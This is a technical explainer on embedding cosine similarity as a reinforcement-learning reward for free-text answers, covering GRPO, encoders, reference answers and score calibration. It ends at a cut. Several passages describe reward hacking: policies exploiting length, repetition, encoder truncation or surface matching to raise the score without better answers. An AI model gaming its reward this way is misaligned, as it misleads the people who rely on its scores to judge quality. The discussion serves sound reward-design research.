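# Embedding cosine similarity as a reward for free-text answers: calibration, rescaling and exploitation

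## What the reward is and how a model is trained on it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, some procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the model so that answers with a high reward become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can compute the reward by comparing the final result with the known one or running the code against tests. Most questions people ask a language model have no such check. An embedding cosine reward instead compares each generated answer with a reference answer written by a person or a stronger model. A second model, the encoder, turns both texts into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, used as a measure of how close the texts are in meaning.

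This reward takes little compute and needs no human rater during training. It is harder to tell whether the reward improves answers, and most of the evidence comes from preprints on small and mid-sized models.

Take the question "Why does bread dough rise?" and the reference answer "Yeast ferments the sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles." Suppose the model produces these three answers:

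| | Generated answer | Identical to the reference? | Words also found in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Microbes feed on sugar and give off CO2, while a stretchy protein network holds that gas in. | No | 2 of 17 |
| Partly right | Yeast in the dough releases a gas. | No | 5 of 7 |
| Wrong | Yeast ferments the sugars in the dough and releases oxygen, which the starch traps as bubbles. | No | 14 of 16 |

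Exact matching gives all three a zero. It suits answers such as the name of a city or a yes or no, and OpenAI's *Graders* documentation recommends its string check for these. Counting shared words ranks the three answers in the reverse of their true order. BLEU, for years the standard metric in machine translation, counts shared runs of words and has the same weakness. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) add in *Beyond BLEU* that a model has trouble learning from such a score because a near-synonym earns no credit, so the model cannot improve gradually through answers that are close in meaning but worded differently.

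Ordinary supervised training is just as rigid, because it raises the probability of each successive word of the reference. *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation* (Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata, 2019) gives the example of "I watched a movie last night" and "I saw a film last night". If one is the reference and the model writes the other, this training counts the two differing words as errors.

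### From two texts to one number

An embedding is the vector that an encoder produces for a text. *RLNVR* (2025) uses a small public encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns any text into a vector of 384 numbers. The encoder is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The information lies in the direction of the whole vector, and no single number has a readable meaning.

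The usual method is contrastive training, which shows the encoder pairs of texts that belong together and texts that do not. Wieting and colleagues used 16.77 million pairs of English paraphrases. For each pair s and s′ they also picked a negative example t, the most similar other sentence in a large batch, and minimized the loss

max(0, δ − cos(s, s′) + cos(s, t)),

where cos stands for the cosine between the embeddings of two sentences and δ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.4, the paraphrases have a cosine of 0.7 and the negative example has 0.5. The loss is then 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.2, and training pulls the paraphrases together and pushes the negative example away. Once the paraphrases lead by at least 0.4, the loss is zero and the triple has nothing more to teach. What counts as "similar" therefore depends on the pairs that the encoder's builders chose. Nobody in this process labels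 sentences as true or false.

The cosine of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, suppose the reference answer has the two-dimensional embedding (3, 4), which has length 5.

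- The paraphrase lies at (4, 3), also of length 5. The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, and 24/25 = 0.96.
- The partly right answer lies at (12, 5), of length 13. The dot product is 36 + 20 = 56, and 56/65 is about 0.86.
- The wrong answer lies at (0, 2), of length 2. The dot product is 8, and 8/10 = 0.80.

Doubling a vector doesn't change its cosine with another vector, because cosine depends only on the angle between them. These results are raw cosines, before any transformation. The invented figures rank the answers correctly, but a real encoder might not, because the wrong answer is still about yeast, dough and bubbles, and the formula doesn't test whether oxygen is the right gas.

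Human ratings of similarity have the same property, in a milder form. Yasui and colleagues cite a public dataset in which people scored the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. The pair "A man is playing a guitar" and "A girl is playing a guitar" scored 2.8, above the midpoint, although the sentences describe different people. Similarity in this sense is a matter of degree, and one wrong fact lowers the score without reducing it to zero.

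### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. In recent work with this reward, the most common training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. One training step on the bread question works as follows.

The policy first writes a group of answers to the same prompt. It samples each word at random from its own probabilities, so the answers differ. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) used eight answers per prompt in its experiments with a cosine reward, but this example uses three. The encoder then embeds each answer and the reference answer. Each answer's reward is the cosine between its embedding and the reference's, and the three rewards here are 0.96, 0.86 and 0.80.

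GRPO next compares each answer with its group. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, write the advantage of an answer as

A = (r − m) / σ,

where r is the answer's reward, m the mean reward of the group and σ the group's standard deviation. In the example m is 0.873 and σ is 0.066. The paraphrase gets an advantage of about +1.31, the partly right answer −0.20 and the wrong answer −1.11. The partly right answer loses ground even though it has a respectable cosine, because it falls below the average of its peers.

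The algorithm then raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for words in answers with a negative one. Each answer gets a single reward, so every word in it has the same advantage, including words that didn't affect the score. GRPO also clips the update, so once the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one passes a set limit, pushing it further doesn't improve the training objective.

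Yasui and colleagues explain one reason for using reinforcement learning: choosing a word from a list of probabilities is not differentiable, so the similarity score cannot pass a gradient back to the policy directly. With reinforcement learning, the encoder only has to return a number.

A KL penalty restrains the policy over the whole run. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a fixed reference model, usually the model at the start of training:

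KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)),

where p(y) is the probability that the policy gives to output y and q(y) the probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two agree. Training subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from what the policy is trying to maximize. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the loss and keeps it out of the reward, so that it does not complicate the advantages. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.001, which is light. Under their formula a divergence of 10 costs the policy 0.01, a tenth of the gap between the paraphrase and the partly right answer.

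GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so a reward is useful only when it differs between answers. If all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This happens with exact matching on the bread question. A continuous score seldom produces ties. When Wieting and colleagues compared candidate translations of the same sentence, their cosine-based score differed between two candidates 99.0% of the time, compared with 85.1% for BLEU.

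A drawback of dividing by σ is that it discards the size of the gaps between rewards. If the three cosines had been 0.960, 0.950 and 0.944, with gaps a tenth as wide, the advantages would have been the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions whose answers vary little in reward, and mentions a proposal to drop the division. Many encoders produce cosines in a narrow range, so with a cosine reward the division can make a meaningless difference in the third decimal place affect the policy as much as a meaningful difference would.

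### Agreement, proxies and reward hacking

People who test such a reward usually begin with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It converts two lists of scores into ranks and measures how far the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the exact reverse. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. A careful reader would rank the bread answers paraphrase, partly right, wrong. The count of shared words ranks them the other way round, so the differences are 2, 0 and 2, the sum of their squares is 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. The invented cosines reach 1.

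The methods differ much less on real data. On two sets of translations that people had judged, Wieting and colleagues found a ρ of 0.58 and 0.53 for the cosine, against 0.54 and 0.50 for BLEU. METEOR, a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms, beat the cosine on both sets, with 0.59 and 0.57. They attributed the difference mostly to fluency, which their cosine did not capture.

Similarity to a reference is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality one wants. Checking how well the proxy measures that quality requires a gold measure, which is a more trusted judgement such as grading by human experts. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy without raising the quality. According to OpenAI's documentation, a practical sign of reward hacking is a model that scores highly with the grader but poorly with human experts.

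A high ρ on answers collected before training does not rule this out. Training reinforces high-scoring answers throughout the run, and the policy may begin to produce kinds of answer that were not in the collection.

### From translation in 2019 to language models in 2025

Embedding similarity was used as a reward, and models exploited it, before GRPO existed. Wieting and colleagues trained systems to translate Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English, with a reward based on the cosine between the embeddings of the translation and the reference. In their first experiments, nothing stopped the model from writing long sentences and repeating words, so they multiplied the cosine by a penalty for any difference in length. A translation twice as long as its reference keeps about 78% of its score.

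With the penalty in place, the new reward beat training on BLEU in all four languages, even when measured by BLEU (28.56 against 27.92 for German). Translators also scored 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5, and every method averaged only about 1. The cosine-based system scored highest in three languages, but its lead over supervised training alone was statistically significant only for Russian (1.31 against 1.22). In Turkish it scored clearly lower than supervised training (0.78 against 0.98), again because of repetition. Turkish also had the weakest starting system by BLEU, and Wieting and colleagues suspect that the reward works only with a model that already translates tolerably well.

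In the same year, Yasui and colleagues used a scorer built on the language model BERT. It took the output and the reference together and predicted how people would rate the pair, instead of computing a cosine between two separate embeddings. Training on this score raised BLEU above the supervised baseline on every test set. On one set of image captions, BLEU rose from 16.44 to 18.31, but a reward based on word overlap raised it to 20.13. The scorer's input did not include the end-of-sentence marker, so the policy got no proper feedback for producing it, and some outputs never ended properly. Yasui and colleagues called the results inconclusive as support for the method.

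Two papers from 2019 use related designs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards* builds on BERTScore, a metric that adds up cosines between individual words in the two texts. *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation* takes its rewards from pretrained sentence-similarity models and reports gains over word-overlap rewards. It also measured those gains with similarity metrics, so they are weak evidence that a reader would find the text better.

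Similarity rewards came back in 2025, when GRPO had worked well in mathematics and researchers wanted to apply it to free text. Li and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings to compare each answer with its reference. Wang and colleagues used plain cosine similarity, on instruction data normally meant for supervised training. *RLNVR* compares a new post with earlier posts, weighted by how successful they were, instead of with a reference written for the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) again uses cosine similarity to a reference text, to teach a model a language with little training data.

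Commercial services adopted the same loop. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a platform that samples several responses per prompt, scores them with a grader the customer chooses and updates the model. The text-similarity graders include BLEU, METEOR and embedding cosine, but OpenAI marks the cosine as available only for evaluations, so a customer could measure a model with it but not train on it. A custom Python grader does not easily avoid this restriction, because it runs without network access and cannot call an outside encoder. Microsoft also listed text similarity among the graders for its version of the service.

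OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, existing customers will not be able to create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, and o4-mini, the only model the reinforcement service supports, is due to shut down on October 23, 2026. Wang et al. and Li et al. trained open-weight Llama and Qwen models with an encoder or scorer they chose themselves, so they did not depend on such a service.

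## Choosing the reference answer, the encoder and the text to compare

Before training starts, someone has to choose the reference answer, the encoder and the part of the policy's output to embed. Papers often describe these choices in a line or two, although each can change which answer in a group gets the highest reward.

### Who writes the reference

Training moves the policy towards whatever the reference contains. An expert can write reliably correct references, but someone has to pay them for each prompt. A stronger model can write references in bulk, but they will contain its mistakes and habits.

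The most direct test of how much it matters who writes the reference used BLEU, the word-matching metric, rather than embeddings. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and had nine models each write a reference for every prompt. It then measured how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had picked. This happened more than 72% of the time with references from strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and 60.9% of the time with references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Always picking the longer answer matches the user's choice 65.1% of the time, so the small model's references did worse than a rule that needs no reference.

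Length also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references reached only 69.5%, and they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of −0.78 between the gap in length and the agreement with users, on a scale from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line. They suspect that the many unmatched phrases in a long text drown out the useful matches. Cosine similarity doesn't count phrases, so length may affect it less or more. Still, it is easy to ask the reference model for answers about as long as those wanted from the policy.

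Reference models that agreed more with users did not reliably produce better policies. When the same team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on references from different models, the correlation between a reference model's agreement with users and the policy's benchmark results was 0.34. They call this moderately strong, but with only five reference models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. References from Claude and o4-mini produced the best policies.

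Models may have written some of the references described as human, so the source of the references is worth checking. Wang and colleagues describe the references in their instruction data as human-labelled, and one of their two datasets is called TULU. Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 collection, which may be a different version. People had written 45.2% of the references in that pool, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest.

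### One reference or several

Many questions have more than one good answer, and scoring against a single reference penalizes the others. In the Chatbot Arena test, BLEU's agreement with users rose to 74.2% when it used five references. A 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences reached 77.6% (the paper's introduction gives 75.6%). A policy trained with five references also beat most of those trained with one.

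BLEU pools its references, so an answer can match a phrase from one and a phrase from another. Cosine similarity compares the whole answer with one whole reference at a time, so the scores for several references have to be combined, usually by taking their maximum or mean. The maximum rewards an answer for being close to any one reference, while the mean rewards it for being close to all of them on average.

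Suppose the question is how to keep bread fresh. One reference answer is to freeze it in slices, the other is to keep it in a bread bin, and their embeddings are 60 degrees apart.

| Generated answer | Cosine with "freeze it" | Cosine with "bread bin" | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points the same way as "freeze it" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Lies halfway between the two | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

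Scoring by the maximum similarity to any reference favors the answer that commits to freezing, while scoring by the mean favors the one in the middle. The middle answer might sensibly recommend both methods, or it might say only that bread keeps better when stored properly.

The reason is simple algebra. If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, as *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) does with the vectors of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the cosine is just the dot product. For an answer a and references r₁ to rₖ,

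(a · r₁ + … + a · rₖ) / k = a · (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k.

Taking the mean therefore amounts to comparing the answer with a single averaged reference. This works well when the references give the same answer in different words, because their differences in wording partly cancel. When they give different answers, the average may not correspond to any good answer.

Taking the maximum score across references works well when the references really differ. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) used it for image captions, which had about five references each. But a single bad reference can reward a wrong answer. If one reference contains the false claim that yeast releases oxygen, an answer that repeats the error gets full marks.

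### The encoder

Wang and colleagues trained with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has tens of millions of parameters, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has 8 billion and is larger than the smallest policy they trained. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) used an encoder with 600 million. Encoder size affects the compute needed for training because the encoder runs on every sampled answer. With 1,024 prompts in a batch and eight answers to each, it processes 8,192 texts per step.

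The larger encoder helped most with the 32-billion-parameter policy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the encoder's greater representational power. But the larger encoder could also process whole answers, while the small one truncated them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of truncation.

An encoder's subject area and language deserve as much attention as its size. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models for their word-by-word metric and found no configuration that clearly beat all the others. They recommend a large English model for English and a multilingual one for other languages, but warn that the multilingual model is less stable for languages with little training data. They also mention SciBERT, a model for scientific text that other researchers used to evaluate scientific summaries. A general encoder may place two drugs or two legal terms close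 together because they appear in similar sentences, even though a specialist would not confuse them.

A quick check can rule out unsuitable encoders. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* measures how varied a model's outputs are by embedding 64 of them per question and averaging the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) over all 2,016 pairs. Someone choosing an encoder can run the same calculation on the policy's own answers. If the distances are tiny but a reader finds the answers quite different, the encoder will give GRPO little signal for telling them apart.

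### Answers longer than the encoder's window

Every encoder has a maximum input length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Wang and colleagues let the policy write up to 4,096 tokens, but the small encoder embedded only the first 512. They judged this sufficient for most outputs, although about seven eighths of a maximum-length answer could not affect the reward.

If the encoder truncates its input at 512 tokens, two answers that are identical up to that point get the same embedding and the same reward, even if one reaches the right conclusion and the other a wrong one. GRPO then reinforces or suppresses the text after the cutoff based only on the text before it, and a policy can learn to exploit this. Truncation may also remove the reference's conclusion if it comes at the end.

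The tokens in the references and sampled answers should be counted with the encoder's own tokenizer, because the policy's may split the text differently. The count should be compared with the limit the software actually applies, since some software sets a default below what the model can handle. If more than a few texts exceed the limit, the options are to shorten the answers, use an encoder with a longer window or compare the texts in pieces.

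Qwen3-Embedding-8B accepts up to 32,000 tokens, which avoids truncation. However, it still compresses a long answer into one vector, and one wrong sentence among a hundred may hardly change that vector. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026), on answering questions about medical images, avoids this problem by embedding each reasoning step separately. It then aligns the steps with those of the reference using dynamic time warping, which matches two sequences in order even if their lengths differ. This keeps local detail, but it requires a reference that also contains steps and a reliable way to split the text.

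### The answer alone, or the reasoning as well

Many policies now write out their reasoning before they answer. The reference usually contains only an answer, so embedding the whole output compares two different kinds of text. Including the reasoning also makes truncation worse. If the policy reasons for 600 tokens and the encoder takes only the first 512, the answer doesn't affect the reward.

The common solution is to have the policy put its answer between markers and to extract that part. *Shaping Explanations* goes further by scoring the explanation and the final answer separately. It uses cosine similarity to compare the policy's explanation with a reference explanation, while a program extracts the final answer and scores it 1 if it exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The medical work also uses exact match for the final answer and embeddings only for the reasoning. This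 split makes sense wherever a program can check part of the output, because similarity is a poor test of a date or a multiple-choice letter.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to speak as a film character. Its output has a block describing the scene, a block of reasoning and the spoken line. They compare only the spoken line with the reference. The scene block earns a reward for matching the video frames, and the scene and reasoning blocks earn another for making the reference line more probable under a frozen model. If a block is missing or empty, any reward that depends on it is zero.

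They also raised the similarity reward's weight from 1.0 to 1.2, keeping the other weights at 1.0. Scores from an LLM judge fell from 74.1 to 71.4 for visual grounding and from 70.5 to 67.3 for fitting the character to the situation. Wang, Shi and colleagues attribute this to surface-level matching. Each of their main results comes from a single training run, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

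When a marker is missing and extraction fails, giving the answer a zero is cleaner than scoring the whole output. Otherwise, badly formatted answers are scored on different text from the others in their group. The reference should go through the same extraction as the answers.

### With or without the prompt

Wang and colleagues' paper on reinforcement learning with supervised reward (RLSR) gives two different definitions of its reward. In the introduction, the reward is the cosine between the embedding of the prompt plus the generated answer and the embedding of the prompt plus the reference. The reward equation in the methods section leaves the prompt out of both embeddings. The two definitions give different values, so anyone reproducing the work from the text has to choose one.

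A shared prompt raises the cosine because both texts now contain an identical passage. For a rough idea of the size, imagine an encoder that simply adds up a prompt vector and an answer vector. Let both have length 1, and let the prompt vector be at right angles to the answer and the reference. If c is the cosine between answer and reference alone, the cosine with the prompt included is

(1 + c) / 2.

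The scores of the three bread answers from the earlier example rise from 0.96, 0.86 and 0.80 to 0.98, 0.93 and 0.90. A completely unrelated answer, with c = 0, gets 0.50.

In this idealized case the advantages stay the same, because the prompt halves every gap between rewards. But a person could easily misinterpret the scores, and a fixed threshold could easily give the wrong result.

The problem gets worse when answers differ in length. Many encoders average over the words of a text, so a long answer outweighs the prompt and a very short one barely changes the embedding. In the same simplified model, the prompt plus an almost empty answer has nearly the same embedding as the prompt alone, and its cosine with prompt plus reference is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A full-length answer with c = 0.4 gets 0.70, so a mediocre attempt would score slightly lower than an almost empty answer. Real encoders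 do not add vectors this neatly, so the effect has to be measured with the encoder being used, for instance by scoring an empty answer.

Embedding the prompt along with the answer can help, because an answer such as "the second one, because it's cheaper" means little without its question. Where possible, asking the policy for self-contained answers is safer than adding the prompt. For a bare yes or no, adding the prompt makes the opposite answers look even more alike, and exact matching works better.

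### Comparing word by word

A single vector per text does not show which parts match. BERTScore keeps one vector per token and compares the tokens. These vectors depend on context, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.

Take the reference "Yeast releases gas" and the answer "Microbes release gas slowly", treat each word as one token, and suppose the cosines are these:

| | Microbes | release | gas | slowly |
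|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| releases | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| gas | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Recall takes the best match for each word of the reference and averages: (0.70 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.85. Precision does the same for each word of the answer: (0.70 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.74. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

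which comes to 0.79 here. Leaving something out costs recall, and adding something the reference lacks costs precision. "Slowly" lowers the score even though it may be true.

Used alone as a reward, recall would not penalise padding, and precision would favour short, cautious answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation. But when they compared twelve image captioning systems, recall had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with one human measure of quality, while F1 had 0.32 and precision had −0.11. The best variant depends on the task, so all three are worth testing.

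BERTScore can also give rare words more weight, which might help it catch a wrong fact. A word's weight is −log of the share of references that contain it. If "the" occurs in 90% of references and "oxygen" in 1%, their weights are about 0.11 and 4.6, so "oxygen" counts more than forty times as much. The weighting raised the recall correlation on captions only from 0.89 to 0.92 and made little consistent difference in translation.

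Zhang and colleagues tested single sentences, so their results are weak evidence about answers of several paragraphs. Chang and colleagues tested BERTScore on general instructions. It agreed with users about as well as BLEU did, and training on it could produce policies of comparable quality.

### Hidden states and cross-encoders

The reward can also compare the policy's own internal vectors, without a separate encoder. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to train models with a fixed-size memory to continue long texts. The model generates k tokens, and the reward is the average cosine similarity between the final-layer vector of each generated token and that of the true token at the same position.

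Models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters generally improved more on long-text tasks with this method than with ordinary next-word training. The method fits fixed-length continuations better than free answers, because one extra word at the start of an answer aligns everything after it with the wrong token. The vectors also come from the model being trained, so the similarity measure changes during the run, which a frozen encoder would at least avoid.

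A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input and returns a single score. It can relate words in the answer to words in the reference before compressing either text into a vector, which in principle makes it easier to detect an answer that has "oxygen" in place of "carbon dioxide". Yasui and colleagues' 2019 BERT-based scorer worked this way.

Cross-encoders are slower than cosine rewards because they process each reference and answer together. With five references and eight answers per prompt, a cross-encoder needs forty passes over longer inputs, while a cosine reward needs eight new embeddings once the references are stored. Each reference and answer must also fit together in the cross-encoder's context window.

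A cross-encoder reads both texts together but can still miss differences in meaning, and what it can detect depends heavily on the pairs in its training data. Zhang and colleagues cite a test with pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which share all their words but not their meaning. The score is the probability that a real paraphrase ranks above a false one, so chance is 0.5. A BERT classifier trained on ordinary question pairs scored 0.96 on ordinary pairs but 0.35 on the scrambled ones. After training on scrambled examples, it scored 0.83 on them. BERTScore, with no training for the task, scored 0.69.

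The same caution applies to rerankers, which search engines use to sort results and which are often cross-encoders. *EAPO* (2026) uses one as part of its reward for open-ended questions, with the reference as the search query and the generated answer as the document. Rerankers learn to score relevance, so a wrong answer about yeast can score highly against a reference about yeast. A reranker's score may also depend on the order of the inputs, whereas cosine similarity does not.

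*Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines the cosine with a more suitable model, an entailment model that checks in both directions whether one text follows from the other or contradicts it. It also counts matching names and other entities. For short factual answers, this directly addresses the cosine's main weakness, but leaves more weights to tune.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, use a frozen cross-encoder to compare steps in an agent's failed attempt with steps in a successful attempt at the same task. A step earns credit only if it matches strongly and reaches a part of the successful attempt that no earlier match has covered. Rewarding the raw score would also give credit for repeated routine actions, which match well without advancing the task. A long answer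 that restates one correct point several times could pose a similar problem, but the experiments cover household and shopping tasks, not written answers.

### Settings to record

Two people can use the same encoder on the same texts and get different cosines. To make a reward reproducible, its builder should write down:

- who or what wrote the references, including the model version and its instructions, how long they are, how many there are per prompt, and whether the reward takes the maximum or the mean;
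- the exact name and version of the encoder, and the layer if the method compares tokens;
- the pooling, meaning how the encoder gets from one vector per token to one per text (it may average them all or take the vector of a particular token at the start or end);
- any prefix, since some encoders expect a short label or instruction before the text and may use different ones for queries and documents;
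- the maximum number of tokens, which end the software cuts off, and what share of answers and references exceed the limit;
- how the program extracts the answer, what it does when extraction fails, and whether it removes formatting;
- whether the prompt is included, and if so in what form;
- whether the vectors are scaled to length 1, and what happens to the cosine before it becomes a reward.

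## Finding out what a raw cosine means

With some encoders, even nonsense can get a raw cosine that looks high on the scale from −1 to 1. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, an online discussion of the encoder GTE-large, a user compared the sentence "The person tells there name" with the random string "rvjxme eogh38ahjf eogaljg ads" and got 0.79. Comparing the same sentence with "My name is Edward" gave only 0.84.

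In a similar discussion, karmiq, in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, ran the same pairs of words through two encoders:

| Pair | multilingual-e5-base | paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat, mouse | 0.897 | 0.313 |
| cat, house | 0.883 | 0.264 |
| cat, clock | 0.872 | 0.039 |

Both encoders rank the pairs in the same order, but a threshold of 0.8 would accept all three pairs with the first encoder and none with the second.

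### Why unrelated texts score far above zero

If an encoder spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) puts the typical deviation from 0 at about 1/√d for vectors of d numbers. Embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 have 384 numbers, so the typical deviation would be about 0.05, and a cosine of 0.79 would almost never occur by chance.

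In practice, embeddings occupy a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 by sampling 1,000 word vectors from each layer and averaging the cosines between them. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. These vectors represent single words inside language models, so the figures don't apply to encoders trained to compare whole texts, but the same geometry can explain high cosines even between unrelated texts.

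Suppose every embedding has length 1 and is the sum of two parts at right angles: a shared part of length c, which is the same for every text, and an individual part. If w is the cosine between the individual parts of two texts, the cosine between the whole embeddings is

c² + (1 − c²)w.

With c = 0.9, two texts with nothing in common (w = 0) score 0.81 and identical texts score 1, so the whole range from unrelated to identical spans only 0.19. Increasing w from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the raw cosine by only 0.019.

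A cosine of 0.95 indicates a very close match if random pairs average 0, but a worse match than the average random pair if they average 0.99. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average cosine of random pairs.

### How the temperature narrows the range

Many encoders owe their narrow range to a setting in their training. Their developers use InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, gives as

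loss = −log(exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)),

where s₊ is the cosine of the matching pair, the sum runs over all the candidates, and τ is the temperature. Dividing by a small temperature magnifies the differences between cosines.

Suppose the match has a cosine of 0.90 and the only other candidate has 0.80. At a temperature of 0.05, the gap of 0.10 divided by the temperature is 2, and the loss is 0.13. At 0.01, the same gap becomes 10 and the loss is 0.00005, so widening the gap would barely reduce the loss. To reach that loss at a temperature of 0.05, the encoder would need a gap of 0.50.

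InfoNCE also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. *UniCLIP* (2022), a paper on matching images with text, shows that adding a constant to every cosine multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 therefore produce the same loss as 0.20 and 0.10. Adding a constant doesn't change the margin loss described earlier either, because that loss depends only on the difference between two cosines.

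Developers of popular encoders attribute their encoders' high cosine scores to a low training temperature. intfloat's documentation for the English encoder *E5-small-v2* reports cosines of around 0.7 to 1.0 and a training temperature of 0.01. BAAI's *bge-base-en* (2023) gives a range of about 0.6 to 1 at the same temperature, and warns that a score above 0.5 does not show that two sentences are similar. Both say that the order of the scores matters, not their absolute value.

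E5's developer gave karmiq the same explanation and said that sentence-transformers models, which include the second encoder in the table, use a temperature of 0.05 by default. E5's lower temperature also improved ranking in the developer's preliminary experiments. A narrow range alone is therefore not a reason to reject an encoder.

karmiq's comparison cannot isolate the temperature, since the two encoders differ in other ways as well. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) compares models trained with the same loss at different temperatures. At low temperatures, matching pairs scored well below 1 and non-matching pairs well above 0. Those models match different kinds of data, such as images and text, so their exact ranges say little about a text encoder.

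### The argument that cosines are arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They studied recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Training fixes these dot products but can leave the cosines between items undetermined.

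For example, suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. A user with the vector (2, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with them. If we triple the first number in every item vector and divide the first number in every user vector by 3, the user's vector becomes (2/3, 1). The dot products are still 3 and 1, so the system makes the same predictions. But the item vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 8/10 = 0.80. If we instead divide the first number in the original item vectors by 3 and triple it in the user vectors, the cosine is −0.80. Because the predictions are the same in all three cases, we can't use the training data to determine which cosine is right.

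The freedom to rescale depends on how training penalizes large values. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties. The first, on the product of the user and item matrices, allows this rescaling and, in an extreme case, a solution in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. The second, on each matrix separately, yields unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity.

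Their proofs cover linear models trained on dot products, and their experiment used simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but they did not test any. One remedy they propose is to train on the cosine itself.

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that contrastive encoders already do this. Their training scales each vector to length 1 before computing the loss, so the optimizer cannot stretch one coordinate and compensate elsewhere. He accepts the objection for models trained on unscaled dot products, and adds that scaling their vectors to length 1 afterwards does not fix their cosines. He argues mathematically and reports no experiments. Scaling during training removes one source of arbitrariness, but E5 is also trained with a contrastive loss and its scores still start at around 0.7.

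For reward design, the objection is mainly a reason to avoid vectors from a model not trained to compare texts, such as the hidden states of an ordinary language model. BAAI likewise says its own encoders need contrastive training before they are used to compute similarity. After this training, the reward designer still has to find out what an encoder's scores mean, and human ratings can help.

### What a cosine of 0.8 means for six encoders

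Tacheny compared the raw cosines of six widely used encoders with human similarity ratings for 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark. He divided the ratings, which run from 0 to 5, by 5 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

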